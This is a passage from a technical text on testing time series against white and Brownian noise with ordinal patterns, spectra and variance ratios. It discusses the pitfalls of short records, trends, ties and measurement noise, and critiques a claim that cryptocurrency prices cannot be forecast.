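Brownian noise can be rejected at the 5% level if the value is beyond about ±2. The corresponding result for white noise, which the statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published in 1874, is that the number of turning points has a mean of 2(n − 2)/3 and a variance of about 8(n − 2)/45.

The turning-rate test depends only on the signs of the increments, so changing volatility does not invalidate it as long as the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The turning rate is also the success rate of always predicting that the last direction will reverse.

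At D = 3 the turning-rate test is also nearly the same as a test based on H, because near the Brownian point H changes by 0.387 times the change in the turning rate, and the other details of the pattern frequencies have no first-order effect on it. This explains why H and C fall on a line.

Bandt applied both tests to the 8,497 daily oil prices. The last column comes from another test, which uses 100,000 simulated walks to compare all 24 frequencies at D = 4 with those of Brownian noise.

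| Period | Turning rate | z | Up-down balance | z | p-value at D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2019 | 0.510 | 1.84 | 0.032 | 2.95 | 0.04% |
| 1986–2001 | 0.506 | 0.76 | 0.025 | 1.58 | 3.8% |
| 2001–2008 | 0.528 | 2.29 | 0.072 | 2.95 | below 0.01% |
| 2009–2014 | 0.509 | 0.67 | 0.044 | 1.65 | 13.6% |
| 2014–2019 | 0.507 | 0.47 | 0.050 | 1.69 | 88.9% |

The turning rate for the whole record is 34 standard errors below 2/3, which rules out white noise. Brownian noise passes the turning-rate test but fails the other two. Bandt attributes the significant balances to the upward trend in prices, but a trend would have to be implausibly steep to explain all the pattern frequencies of the whole record.

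These rejections are of little use to a forecaster. A balance of 0.032 means that the price rose on 51.6% of days, so always guessing a rise would have been right only slightly more than half the time. It doesn't show that the average change was positive, since a few large falls can offset many small rises. The result for 2001–2008 is weaker than it looks, because Bandt chose the periods by eye and chose this one for its steep rise. Changing the lag can also change the p-value of the test at D = 4 by a factor of ten or more.

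A series can have the same turning rate as a random walk, 1/2, and still have partly predictable increments. Tarnopolski (2019), in *Analytical representation of Gaussian processes in the A-T plane*, shows that a stationary series in which each value is the sum of the two latest Gaussian shocks has this turning rate. It therefore has the same H and C as Brownian noise at D = 3 and τ = 1, but a forecaster with a long record can work out the latest shocks and use them to explain half the variance of the next increment.

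Tarnopolski pairs the turning rate with the Abbe value, which is half the mean squared increment divided by the variance of the series. The Abbe value is 1 for white noise, 0.5 for the sum of two successive shocks, and about 3/n for Brownian noise. With 1,000 values, the Brownian figure is about 0.003, which is easy to distinguish from 0.5.

### Scrambling the phases

None of these tests shows whether a nonlinear model could beat a linear one. James Theiler and colleagues proposed a test for this in 1992, based on artificial series that they called surrogate data. The analyst:

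1. splits the record into sine waves with a Fourier transform;
2. keeps the size of each wave but gives it a random phase;
3. adds the waves up again, which gives a surrogate with exactly the same periodogram as the data but no nonlinear structure;
4. calculates a statistic that the periodogram does not determine, such as H or the error of a nonlinear forecast, for the data and for each surrogate;
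5. rejects the null if the data stand out.

For example, if a nonlinear forecast has a lower error on the data than on each of 19 surrogates, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. Forecast error is a good statistic here because a rejection is then direct evidence about whether nonlinear forecasting helps.

The logistic map clearly fails this test. Its surrogates resemble Gaussian white noise and have an H near 1 at D = 3, well above the map's H of 0.831.

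The test can reject the noise model because the series has changing volatility, a shift in its mean halfway through the record or a non-Gaussian distribution, so rejection does not prove that the series is chaotic, or even that nonlinear methods can forecast its mean. A common variant deals with non-Gaussian distributions by giving the surrogates the same set of values as the data. If the level of the series wanders, the analyst should scramble the increments instead, to avoid the artificial jump from the last value back to the first.

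### The variance ratio

If the aim is to beat the last value, the most direct question is whether the increments are correlated. Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay addressed it in 1988 with the variance ratio, which compares changes over q steps with changes over one:

VR(q) = (variance of q-step changes) / (q × variance of one-step changes)

The variance ratio is 1 for uncorrelated increments, because the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. A ratio above 1 means that changes tend to continue, and a ratio below 1 means that they tend to reverse. At q = 2 the ratio is 1 plus the correlation between successive increments, and squaring that correlation gives the R² of a linear forecast based on the previous increment. Lo and MacKinlay found a VR(2) of 1.30 for weekly returns on an equally weighted index of American shares from 1962 to 1985, which implies a correlation of about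 0.30 and an R² of about 9% for a forecast based on the previous week.

If the increments are independent, the standard error of VR(2) is 1/√n. Lo and MacKinlay also give a version of the test that remains valid when volatility changes, so a rejection is evidence of correlation and not just of changing volatility. This version is therefore more relevant to a forecaster than a test of independent increments.

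Ranking loses power when the increments are Gaussian. With 1,000 increments, VR(2) rejects at a sample correlation of about 0.06. The turning-rate test needs a correlation of about 0.10, and would need roughly 2.5 times as many observations to match VR(2). Its advantage is that a few extreme values hardly affect it.

The choice of q matters as much as the choice of test. For Tarnopolski's sum of two shocks, VR(2) is exactly 1, as in a random walk, because successive increments are uncorrelated. But increments two steps apart have a correlation of −0.5, so VR(4) is 0.5. The variance ratio cannot detect purely nonlinear dependence at any q.

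### When a test does not reject

A level series with 1,000 windows and an H of exactly 0.967 at D = 3 passes the random-walk test as well as any series could. But the 95% range for H at this length, 0.955 to 0.979, also includes the long-run values for fractional Brownian motion with any h between about 0.42 and 0.56. At either end of that range of h, knowing the last increment reduces the variance of the next by about 1%. The result is equally compatible with the sum of two shocks, for which the forecastable share is 50%.

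More data would narrow the range of h but would not exclude the sum of two shocks unless the analyst also changed D, τ or the statistic. It is therefore useful to simulate the alternatives that matter to a forecaster and report how often the test detects them. A non-rejection shows only that the series is compatible with the null at the available sample size.

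## Errors from short and non-stationary data

Many analysts compare H or α directly with the long-run values for white and Brownian noise. This can mislead them, because a short record lowers H, and a mild trend can make white noise look almost Brownian. Simulating noise records of the same length as the data allows for the effects of a small sample.

### Too many patterns for the data

As D increases, the number of possible patterns, D!, soon exceeds the length of any record an analyst is likely to have. A common rule is to use at least 5·D! values. Cuesta-Frau, Murillo-Escobar and colleagues (2019), in *Embedded Dimension and Time Series Length*, measured the required length more directly by calculating H on longer and longer stretches of a record and noting when it came within 2% of its final value and stayed there. The last column below gives their results for independent Gaussian values.

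| D | D! | 5·D! | Bias of H for white noise at that length | Patterns missing by chance | Length at which H settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 | −0.047 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 4 | 24 | 120 | −0.030 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 5 | 120 | 600 | −0.021 | 0.8 | 500 |
| 6 | 720 | 3,600 | −0.015 | 5 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 25,200 | −0.012 | 34 | 55,000 |

The rule of 5·D! ensures that most patterns have a chance to appear, but it does not remove the bias. Even in white noise, the patterns in a finite sample never occur exactly equally often, and any unevenness lowers H. With N windows, treated as independent, H falls short of 1 on average by about

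(D! − 1) / (2N ln D!)

With 180 windows at D = 4, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.020, a third of the true difference between white and Brownian noise at that order. With 1,000 windows at D = 6, it gives 0.055, and the actual shortfall is slightly larger, about 0.06. White noise then has an average H of about 0.94, not far above the long-run Brownian value of about 0.9.

The bias is just as large for Brownian noise. *Statistics and modelling of order patterns in univariate time series* reports simulations of 100,000 random walks at each of several lengths. The results for D = 4, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, are:

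| Values | Average H | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.899 | −0.040 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.920 | −0.019 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.930 | −0.009 | 0.014 |
| 800 | 0.934 | −0.005 | 0.010 |
| Long run | 0.939 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the record halves the bias, so an analyst can estimate the bias and remove it. The corrected value is twice the H of the whole record minus the average H of its two halves. The average H is 0.920 for 200 values and 0.899 for 100 values, which gives a corrected value of 2 × 0.920 − 0.899 = 0.941, close to the true 0.939.

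*Estimating Permutation Entropy Variability via Surrogate Time Series* applies the Miller–Madow correction to ordinal patterns. The correction adds (M − 1)/2N to the entropy before normalisation, where M is the number of different patterns observed. For a random walk of 100 values at D = 4, it adds at most 0.119 nats, while the bias is 0.126 nats. More elaborate corrections exist, but *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* points out that reducing the bias further tends to increase the scatter.

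The bias matters less when an analyst compares records of equal length. Cuesta-Frau and colleagues could distinguish heartbeat recordings with and without an episode of irregular rhythm from about 45 values each at D = 3, because both groups had a similar bias. A theoretical noise does not share the record's bias, so the bias affects a comparison between the two. The length of a record may bias weighted permutation entropy, so *Detecting stochasticity in population time series using a non-parametric test* proposes a randomised test for population records, which are often short.

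### Overlapping windows and missing patterns

The formula for the bias ignores the overlap between windows. This overlap keeps the pattern frequencies more even than independent draws would. In white noise it reduces the bias by about a third at D = 3 but only by about a tenth at D = 4, from 11.5/N to 10.2/N nats. For 180 windows, the bias is therefore about 0.018 rather than 0.020.

Using only windows that do not overlap would make the simple formula correct, but it would discard most of the windows. Little and Kane (2017), in *Variance of permutation entropy and the influence of ordinal pattern selection*, found that overlap reduces the variance of H, which makes it easier to tell two systems apart. But overlap also makes that variance harder to estimate, so a test that relies on the estimate can produce more false positives and false negatives. Simulating complete records avoids the problem,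 because the simulated windows overlap in the same way.

At high orders, an analyst can easily mistake patterns that are missing by chance for forbidden ones. About 180 of the 720 patterns are missing from 1,000 windows of white noise at D = 6. Correlated noise makes the mistake more likely because some of its patterns are rare. Pattern 3142 has a probability of 0.015 in Brownian noise, so nearly a quarter of random walks with 100 values don't contain it.

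Rosso and colleagues studied how the number of missing patterns at D = 6 changes as the record grows. The logistic map lacked 645 of the 720 patterns at every length from 1,000 to 100,000 values. When they added noise to the map, the number fell roughly exponentially, but more slowly than in the noise alone. It also fell more slowly when the noise was more strongly correlated. An analyst should therefore compare the decline with that of coloured noise with a similar α, because an ordinary random walk could appear partly deterministic when compared with white noise.

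### How record length limits the slope

A short record makes the spectral slope uncertain. If an analyst uses the n^0.65 lowest frequencies, the large-sample standard error of the local Whittle estimate of α is 0.21 with 128 values, 0.11 with 1,024 and 0.05 with 10,000. Csanády and colleagues fit the complete spectrum, which needs fewer values for the same accuracy, but only if their model holds. With 128 values of white noise, a local Whittle estimate of 0.4 is within two standard errors of the true α, which is 0. An analyst who took that estimate at face value would expect a one-step R² of 9%, when the true R² is also 0.

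Estimating α accurately from ordinal patterns still requires long records. Boaretto and colleagues tested their neural network on 1,000 simulated noises at each of many lengths. Its error was larger for steep spectra, but it fell as the records grew and became very small beyond 10,000 values. The gap they measured between a series and its closest coloured noise was less sensitive to record length. Even with fewer than 100 values, it stayed below 0.1 for the noises, and with 1,000 it exceeded 0.2 for every chaotic system. But a record of 100 values has only 95 windows at D = 6, so its H cannot exceed ln 95/ln 720, or 0.69, even for white noise. The reference noise must therefore have the same length as the data.

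Some estimates of the Hurst exponent have the same bias as H. *Hurst Exponents For Short Time Series* (2012) examines a method that estimates the exponent, h, from how quickly the entropy of a motion's displacements grows with the time interval. Over longer intervals the displacements spread over more cells, so the entropy is underestimated more and h is likely to be too low. To reduce this error, the paper proposes an entropy estimate that minimises the sum of its squared bias and its variance, averaged over the possible cell probabilities.

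### Trends and steps that look like 1/f² noise

A straight line contains no noise at all, yet its periodogram falls as 1/f². If the line rises by b at each step, the periodogram at every frequency λⱼ is

I(λⱼ) = (b²n/2π) / |2 sin(λⱼ/2)|²

This has exactly the shape of a random walk's spectrum, with b²n in place of the variance of the shocks. The cause is the artificial jump from the last value back to the first. A single step of size A after k values gives

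I(λⱼ) = (A²/2πn) × 4 sin²(πjk/n) / |2 sin(λⱼ/2)|²

The additional factor, 4 sin²(πjk/n), varies between 0 and 4, so the power falls roughly as 1/f² but with ripples. A step exactly halfway through the record produces no power at even values of j.

Even a modest trend can dominate the fitted slope. Suppose that 1,000 independent Gaussian values have a standard deviation of 1, and that a line adds a total rise of 2 over the whole record. The line accounts for only a quarter of the variance, but it contributes more power than the noise at each of the ten lowest frequencies. A log-periodogram regression then gives these results on average:

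| Number of lowest frequencies used | Average α |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 31 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Once the line is known, the best forecast is its next value, because the deviations from it are white noise. An analyst who trusted the first estimate would instead forecast the last observed value, which doubles the error variance.

Subtracting a fitted line solves the problem if the trend is linear, but if the series is a random walk, it removes some of the series' real variation. On average, subtracting a line fitted to a random walk of length n reduces its mean squared deviation from n/6 to n/15 times the variance of the shocks. This removes power at the lowest frequencies and makes the estimated spectral slope too shallow.

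Tapering is another way to remove the artificial jump. With the common Hann taper, which follows one cycle of a cosine, the power from a linear trend falls as 1/f⁶ instead of 1/f². In the example above, only the two lowest frequencies would still contain more trend than noise, and the analyst could leave them out.

Neither tapering nor taking increments removes the effect of a step in the middle of a record. A taper acts mainly at the ends. Taking increments turns a linear trend into a constant, which is removed by subtracting the mean, but it turns a step into a single spike with equal power at all frequencies. When the analyst adds 2 to the slope to convert it back to that of the original series, the step still looks like 1/f² noise.

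Subtracting separate means before and after the step works if its date is known from other evidence, such as a record of when an instrument was replaced. Searching the data for the date is risky, because a wandering series always seems to contain breaks. Bandt used a standard method to search the oil prices for a change in mean, and it put the first break in late 2004, with prices about 50 dollars higher on average afterwards. That date fell in the middle of a long climb, and nothing had changed then.

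The way the height of the spectrum changes with the length of the record can also help distinguish a straight line, a single step and a random walk. At a fixed frequency, the power of the line grows in proportion to the length, the power of the step shrinks, and the average power of the random walk stays the same. Krapf and colleagues recommend this kind of check for persistent fractional Brownian motion, whose slope also looks like 2. For the vacuoles in their amoeba, doubling the length of the record should raise the power by about 26%. The check requires many records of the same process because the height varies widely between random paths.

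### Breaks that look like long memory

Weaker trends and occasional shifts can produce any slope between those of white and Brownian noise. Rabi Bhattacharya, Vijay Gupta and Edward Waymire proved in 1983 that rescaled-range analysis can show persistence in short-memory noise if the noise has a slowly fading trend. If the trend fades as t^(−0.3), the estimated h tends to 0.7 (equivalent to α = 0.4), even when the noise around the trend is white.

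In 2001, Francis Diebold and Atsushi Inoue obtained a similar result for random shifts in the mean. If the mean shifts with probability p at each step, the variance of the sum of n values grows in proportion to p·n³. For long memory with parameter d, it grows as n^(2d+1). The two growth rates match if p shrinks in proportion to n^(2d−2), which means that shifts are rare relative to the length of the record. A single record has only one length, so some rate of shifting will match almost any estimate of d.

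Repeating the fit with different numbers of frequencies helps to distinguish between the explanations. A true power law gives similar slopes each time. Trends and rare shifts give a steeper slope as the range narrows to the lowest frequencies, as in the table above, while a stationary series with short memory, such as the one with a coefficient of 0.95, gives a flatter one.

The analyst can also split the record and fit each part. Long memory should give about the same α in every part, whereas a slope caused by a few shifts should largely vanish in the parts that contain no shift. This check is weak for short records, because the standard error grows as the parts get shorter. The distinction may matter less for forecasting than for explanation. Both models give recent values more weight than a fixed mean does, and Diebold and Inoue accept that a long-memory model may predict well even if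 the true cause is structural change.

### Drift and changing dynamics in ordinal patterns

Slow trends barely affect ordinal patterns at short lags. In the example of white noise on a rising line, the line adds only 0.002 standard deviations per step, so the probability of a rise goes from 50% to 50.06%. H at τ = 1 is therefore still close to its white-noise value, although the spectral slope can look almost Brownian. A step in the mean affects only the windows that straddle it, or two windows when D = 3 and τ = 1.

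Order patterns are robust to trends because they require only the increments of a series to be stationary, not its level. The exact condition is even weaker, requiring only that the probability of each pattern stay the same over time. *Statistics and modelling of order patterns in univariate time series* calls this order stationarity.

Steady drift satisfies the condition but still changes the pattern frequencies. If a random walk with Gaussian shocks drifts upwards by a tenth of the shocks' standard deviation at each step, the probability of 123 rises from 25% to 29.1% and that of 321 falls to 21.2%. H at D = 3 barely moves, from 0.967 to 0.962, because the gain in one pattern largely offsets the loss in the other. The up-down balance is therefore a better check for drift than H.

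However, an unequal balance does not always indicate drift. Bandt gives the example of a price that rises every day from Monday to Friday and falls back over the weekend. Four of its five changes each week are rises, yet it has no trend. For the oil prices, a drift large enough to explain all the pattern frequencies would have taken the price above 300 dollars by 2019, when it was about 60.

Changes in the dynamics are a more serious problem. If the first half of a record is white noise and the second half Brownian, the D = 3 frequencies for the whole record are the average of the white-noise and Brownian frequencies. These match those of fractional Brownian motion with h = 0.28 exactly, so the analyst would wrongly infer a single process with strongly reversing increments.

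The remedy is to calculate the frequencies in successive stretches of the record, if each stretch is long enough. Bandt did this with brain recordings from sleeping volunteers, which had 15,000 values in every 30 seconds. One volunteer had a turning rate of 0.35 to 0.45 while awake and below 0.2 during the first deep sleep. With only 250 daily prices, the standard error of H at D = 3 is about 0.012, which is large enough to hide most changes of interest.

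A longer record can therefore be worse than a shorter one. Cuesta-Frau and colleagues calculated H for blood and brain pressure in a child with a brain injury, using more than a million readings over six hours. H never settled, even at low orders, and they recommend checking very long records for stationarity before calculating H.

### Ties and rounding

Ordinal patterns assume that no two values in a window are equal, but rounded data often contain ties. Many programs rank the earlier of two tied values as lower. Zunino, Olivares and colleagues (2017), in *Permutation entropy based time series analysis*, showed that this rule makes coarsely recorded random numbers look correlated.

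When tosses of a fair coin are recorded as 0 and 1, half of all windows of three tosses count as 123, including 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1. Pattern 321 never occurs, because it would need three different values. The logistic map never produces this pattern either. H for the coin is 0.774 instead of 1. With ten equally likely values, 22% of windows count as 123 and 12% as 321, which gives H = 0.992. This is low enough for a test with 1,000 windows to reject independence, although the values are independent.

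Breaking ties at random, as Bandt and Pompe suggested, restores H = 1 for independent values but creates errors in series with more structure. *An empirical evaluation of alternative methods of estimation for Permutation Entropy* (Traversaro and Risk, 2017) compared six ways of treating the ties that arose when the values of 39 chaotic series were cut to one decimal place.

| Treatment | Effect on H in the chaotic series |
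|---|---|
| Breaking ties at random | Too high, especially when the true H is low |
| Leaving out windows with ties | Too low when the true H is low, little bias when it is high |
| Adding new patterns for ties (two versions) | Too low |
| Order of appearance | Among the two smallest errors |
| Weighted assignment | Among the two smallest errors |

Weighted assignment first counts the patterns in windows without ties. It then assigns each tied window to one of the patterns it could have come from, with probabilities proportional to those counts. For example, the window 7, 1, 1 could have been 312 or 321. If 312 is three times as common as 321 among the untied windows, the method assigns it 312 with probability 3/4. Unlike random tie-breaking, weighted assignment does not create false occurrences of forbidden patterns.

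Ranking tied values by order of appearance did well here on one set of chaotic maps, where many patterns are absent anyway, but it is wrong for noise, which is consistent with the result for random numbers. An analyst testing for noise should round the simulated series and treat its ties exactly as in the data. The choice of treatment then affects the power of the test but not its size. In the power spectrum, rounding to a fine unit q usually acts like white measurement noise with variance q²/12.

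### Gaps and weekends

Ordinal patterns can still be counted when a series has gaps, because an analyst can leave out every window that contains a missing value. Bienaymé already combined turning points from several separate short series. The spectrum requires an unbroken record, so analysts may be tempted to fill gaps with straight lines. This smooths the series and makes the spectrum too steep. It also distorts the pattern counts, because filling a gap of g values creates g windows at D = 3 that can only be steady rises or steady falls.

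Market data have regular gaps that analysts usually ignore, treating Monday as the day after Friday. If weekend moves are only larger than others, the frequencies of the D = 3 patterns in a random walk do not change. A window that ends with the weekend move and one that begins with it have opposite effects on these frequencies, which cancel out at D = 3 but need not at larger D.

Bandt argues that the irregular calendar also helps explain why the oil prices have similar pattern frequencies at different lags. One-step changes span either one day or three days, and most three-step changes span five days. Similar frequencies across lags are therefore weaker evidence of Brownian scaling in daily prices than in regularly sampled data.

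### Measurement noise and the choice of lag

Measurement noise makes a random walk's increments appear to reverse, because an error that raises one reading raises the change before it and lowers the change after it. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the shocks, successive recorded increments have a correlation of −1/6, and H at D = 3 rises from 0.967 to 0.985, the value for fractional Brownian motion with h = 0.37. The reversals explain about 3% of the variance of the next recorded increment, so they help to forecast the next reading, but not the underlying quantity's next move.

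The effect fades at longer lags, where the walk has moved farther and the errors are no larger. At τ = 10 the correlation between successive changes in the example is only −0.024. In the spectrum, the same noise flattens the slope at high frequencies, so an analyst should fit the slope at lower frequencies.

Sampling too often can have the opposite effect. Neuder, Bradley and colleagues (2020) describe how an instrument, or the system itself, can mix neighbouring values when measurements are too close together in time. They detect the mixing by varying the time resolution at which they calculate permutation entropy. Tarnopolski's sum of two successive shocks is a simple example. It matches Brownian noise at D = 3 and τ = 1, but at τ = 2 the values in a window share no shocks and H is exactly 1. An analyst who used only τ = 1 could mistake this smoothed white noise for a random walk.

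Longer lags leave fewer windows, and those windows carry less independent information. In Bandt's simulations of Brownian noise, the variance of both the turning rate and the up-down balance grew almost linearly with the lag. Averaging over lags 1 to 3 made the turning rate more precise but did not help the balance. It is safest to choose a short range of lags in advance and report the results for all of them, since picking the lag with the most striking result invalidates the test.

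### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge a comparison with noise only if the analyst reports:

- the number of values, the sampling interval, and the number of windows for each D and τ;
- whether each result refers to the level or the increments;
- any detrending, tapering or splitting of the record, with the results before and after;
- α and its standard error for several ranges of frequencies;
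- H and C at several lags, next to values for simulated noise of the same length and rounding;
- the number of patterns that never occurred, and the number expected to be missing by chance;
- the share of windows with ties or missing values, and how the analyst treated them;
- the likely size of the measurement error relative to a typical increment;
- the same diagnostics for each half of the record.

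## Does resemblance to Brownian noise show that a series cannot be forecast?

Some analysts go from a close match with Brownian noise to the conclusion that forecasting is pointless. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The series matches Brownian noise in its spectral slope and its pattern frequencies.
2. It is therefore a random walk.
3. The past of a random walk does not help to forecast its increments.
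4. The series therefore cannot be forecast.

Puoti, Pittorino and Roveri (2024) make this kind of argument about five cryptocurrencies in *Quantifying Cryptocurrency Unpredictability*. They also ran twelve forecasting models on the same prices, so readers can compare the conclusion drawn from the resemblance with the models' results.

### Five cryptocurrencies

The data are daily dollar prices from 3 July 2020 to 21 December 2023, with 1,267 values for each currency. Puoti and colleagues kept roughly the last six months for testing and trained the models on the three years, one year or six months before that. After each forecast, they added one day to the training data and forecast again.

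On the complexity-entropy plane, all five prices lay on the curve of coloured noises, and their spectra ran parallel to a 1/f² line. The permutation Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares pattern frequencies one by one, gave these values for the whole period:

| Price | White noise | Pink noise | Brownian noise | 1/f^2.5 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.355 | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0.338 |
| Ethereum | 0.356 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.339 |
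| Litecoin | 0.368 | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.334 |
| Binance Coin | 0.358 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.353 |
| XRP | 0.351 | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.374 |

Four of the five are closest to Brownian noise, and XRP is closest to pink noise.

The next table gives the average percentage errors of eight of the models across all five currencies and three training windows. N-BEATS and the LSTM are neural networks, and Prophet is designed for series with strong seasonal patterns.

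| Model | 1 day ahead | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.64 | 4.62 | 11.22 |
| Last value plus average drift | 1.64 | 4.72 | 11.71 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.64 | 4.61 | 11.27 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.63 | 4.70 | 11.73 |
| Random forest | 1.99 | 6.53 | 16.78 |
| N-BEATS | 2.38 | 6.56 | 16.23 |
| Prophet | 10.19 | 12.65 | 21.17 |
| LSTM | 53.43 | 55.49 | 60.13 |

Puoti and colleagues conclude that forecasting these prices from their own history is "essentially comparable to pure noise forecasting".

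### How close the match is

Puoti and colleagues show a 1/f² line on a plot but report no fitted slope, so they give no estimate of α. With 1,267 values, a local Whittle estimate from the n^0.65 lowest frequencies has a standard error of about 0.10, so true slopes from 1.8 to 2.2 would be hard to tell from 2. They also applied no preprocessing, although a trend, or the artificial jump from the last value back to the first, can pull a raw slope towards 2. This uncertainty matters little for one-day forecasts if the prices follow a power law at every frequency, because a linear model would explain only 1% to 2% of the variance of the increments even if the slope were 1.8 or 2.2.

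The distances have no error bars, and sampling alone accounts for much of their size. If two records come from the same process, and each has N windows and M possible patterns, their average distance is roughly

√((M − 1)/4N)

This approximation treats the windows as independent. At D = 5, the order that Puoti and colleagues chose for their longest training window, M is 120 and N is 1,263, which gives a distance of 0.15, or 0.18 on the scale where the largest possible distance is 1. Bitcoin's 0.194 is therefore not far above the distance expected between two random walks of this length. Under the same approximation, the scatter of such a distance is about 0.01, so the difference of 0.017 between Bitcoin's distances to pink and Brownian noise is weak evidence for either.

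How the analyst generates the reference noise also matters. The Boaretto team's experiments showed that a random walk does not have the same ordinal patterns as noise whose spectrum follows 1/f² up to the highest frequency. At D = 3, a random walk is only about 1.5 times as far from pink noise generated the same way as it is from this 1/f² noise. If Puoti and colleagues generated their references this way, even a perfect random walk would have been at fairly similar distances from the two. XRP's closer match to pink noise would then be weak evidence about whether its increments tend to reverse.

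The distance between two shuffled copies of the record, which Zunino and colleagues use as their baseline, would be a better standard of comparison. To make each copy of a price series, the analyst shuffles the increments and adds them up again, so the comparison requires no artificial noise.

Puoti and colleagues also report that the prices moved towards white noise on the plane as the window became shorter, which they read as growing randomness. But they used D = 5 for the three-year window and D = 4 for the one-year and six-month windows. In simulations by DeFord and Moore, the same random walk of 2,000 values had an H of 0.916 at D = 5 and 0.942 at D = 4. Lowering D therefore moves a random walk towards white noise by itself.

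A change in D can't explain any movement between one year and six months, because D stayed at 4, but chance could. With about 200 values, H for a random walk has a standard deviation of 0.020 at that order, which is a third of the distance between Brownian and white noise. Cryptocurrency prices also tend to rise and fall together, so all five could easily shift in the same direction by chance.

Puoti and colleagues found that the spectra followed 1/f² in every window, which contradicts the idea of growing randomness. And if prices over six months had been white noise, it would have been easier to improve on a forecast that repeats the last value, because predicting the mean would have halved the error variance.

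### Series that pass for a random walk

Bandt argues that traders remove any link between returns that they can profit from. This is a good reason, independent of the diagnostics, to think that a price that resembles Brownian noise is probably close to a random walk, at least in its mean. The argument does not apply to river levels or temperatures, because trading does not remove the links between their successive values. Even in markets, links can persist if they are too weak to cover trading costs or too slow for traders to wait for.

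A slow return to the mean is the simplest example. Suppose that each deviation of a price from a fixed mean equals 0.98 times the previous deviation plus a fresh Gaussian shock. The best forecast of the change over the next k steps is −(1 − 0.98^k) times the present deviation, and it removes this share of the variance of the change:

R² = (1 − 0.98^k)/2

| Steps ahead, k | R² of the change |
|---|---|
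| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 34 | 25% |
| 100 | 43% |

A model that looks useless one day ahead can thus be valuable over a month or two. Having to estimate the mean from 1,000 past values lowers R² at 34 steps by only about two percentage points.

The usual diagnostics barely distinguish this series from Brownian noise. For cycles shorter than about 70 steps, its spectral slope is within 0.1 of a random walk's. The slope falls below 1 only for cycles longer than about 311 steps, and a record of 1,000 values contains only three frequencies in that range. At D = 3 and τ = 1, H is 0.968 for this series and 0.967 for Brownian noise. The turning-rate test would need about 100,000 values to detect the difference between them.

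Longer lags help, but the length of the record limits how much. At τ = 34, the long-run H is 0.991, clearly different from 0.967, but a record of 1,000 values contains only 29 separate stretches of 34 steps. The variance ratio for 34-step changes is 0.73 instead of 1, and its standard error with 1,000 increments is about 0.21. The gap would reach two standard errors with about 2,400 increments.

Chaos gives a more extreme counterexample. Take the logistic map, x → 4x(1−x), subtract its mean of ½ from every value, and use the results as the increments of a new series. Each increment then follows from the one before it:

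next increment = ½ − 4 × (last increment)²

An increment of 0.2 or −0.2 is followed by 0.34, then by 0.038 and 0.494. Because the next increment does not depend on the sign of the last one, successive increments are uncorrelated, and the increments have a flat spectrum. Their running sum therefore has the same average spectrum as a random walk, with a slope near 2, and its variance ratio is 1 over any number of steps. But each increment can be forecast exactly one step ahead.

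Ordinal patterns do distinguish this series from Brownian noise. A rise is never followed by a larger fall, so pattern 231 never occurs, and H is 0.86 at D = 3. But this difference disappears if the analyst keeps only every fifth value of the map before adding the values up.

| Pattern | Random walk | Sum of every value | Sum of every fifth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
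| 132 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 213 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 231 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 312 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 321 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The frequencies in the last column differ from those of a random walk by less than 0.0005, and the spectrum still matches. Applying the formula five times to the last increment forecasts the next one. With exact values, R² is 100%, but a small error in the last increment typically grows about 32-fold over the five applications, so the data must be accurate.

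The logistic map matters as an example because it satisfies the first step of the argument, at D = 3 and τ = 1, as well as any series could, even though nobody expects a currency to follow it. An analyst who infers a random walk from such a match also has to assume, for instance, that the series is linear and Gaussian and that its spectral slope is the same at all frequencies. The diagnostics don't test all of these assumptions.

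### What a true random walk leaves open

If the series is a random walk, its past does not help predict the next increment once the distribution of increments is known. That distribution can still help with forecasting. If the increments have a non-zero mean, the best forecast of the next value is the last value plus this drift.

Even without drift, the last value is the best forecast only under squared error and similar losses. If a walk's steps are +1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3, the average step is zero, but always predicting a rise is right two times in three. Repeating the last value gives a mean absolute error of 4/3, while adding 1 to it reduces the error to 1, which is 25% lower. Puoti and colleagues scored their models by absolute percentage error, so a skewed distribution of daily changes could have allowed another forecast to beat the last value in their contest,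 even if the changes did not depend on the past. Their drift model adds the average past change, so it would miss a gain that depends on the median.

The size of future changes may also be forecastable when their mean is not, as with the dollar–euro rate. Independent increments exclude this, but the weaker martingale property does not. In a standard volatility model called GARCH, each return is a random draw whose variance depends on the past. With one plausible choice of numbers,

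tomorrow's variance = 0.05 + 0.1 × (today's return)² + 0.85 × today's variance

The long-run variance is 1. After a return of 4 on a day when the variance was 1, the next day's variance rises to 2.5, and the 95% range for the next return widens from ±1.96 to ±3.10. The excess variance halves in about two weeks. If the random draws are Gaussian, past returns explain none of the variance of the next return but about 9% of the variance of its square.

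A price built from these returns would look like Brownian noise. Its increments are uncorrelated and their signs behave like fair coin tosses, so its spectral slope and turning rate match those of a random walk. A bank that has to set aside money against losses, or a trader who prices options, could use such forecasts every day.

Puoti and colleagues forecast only price levels, so their results don't show whether volatility can be forecast. They cite earlier work that forecast cryptocurrency volatility with GARCH-type models and outside variables.

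### Outside variables

The third step of the argument applies only to forecasts made from the series' own past. Suppose each day's price change is the sum of a figure published the evening before, with variance 1, and an independent shock with variance 4. If the published figures are independent from day to day, the price is an exact random walk, and no analysis of its history can produce a better forecast than the last value. But a forecaster who reads the figure can reduce the variance of the forecast error by 20%, from 5 to 4.

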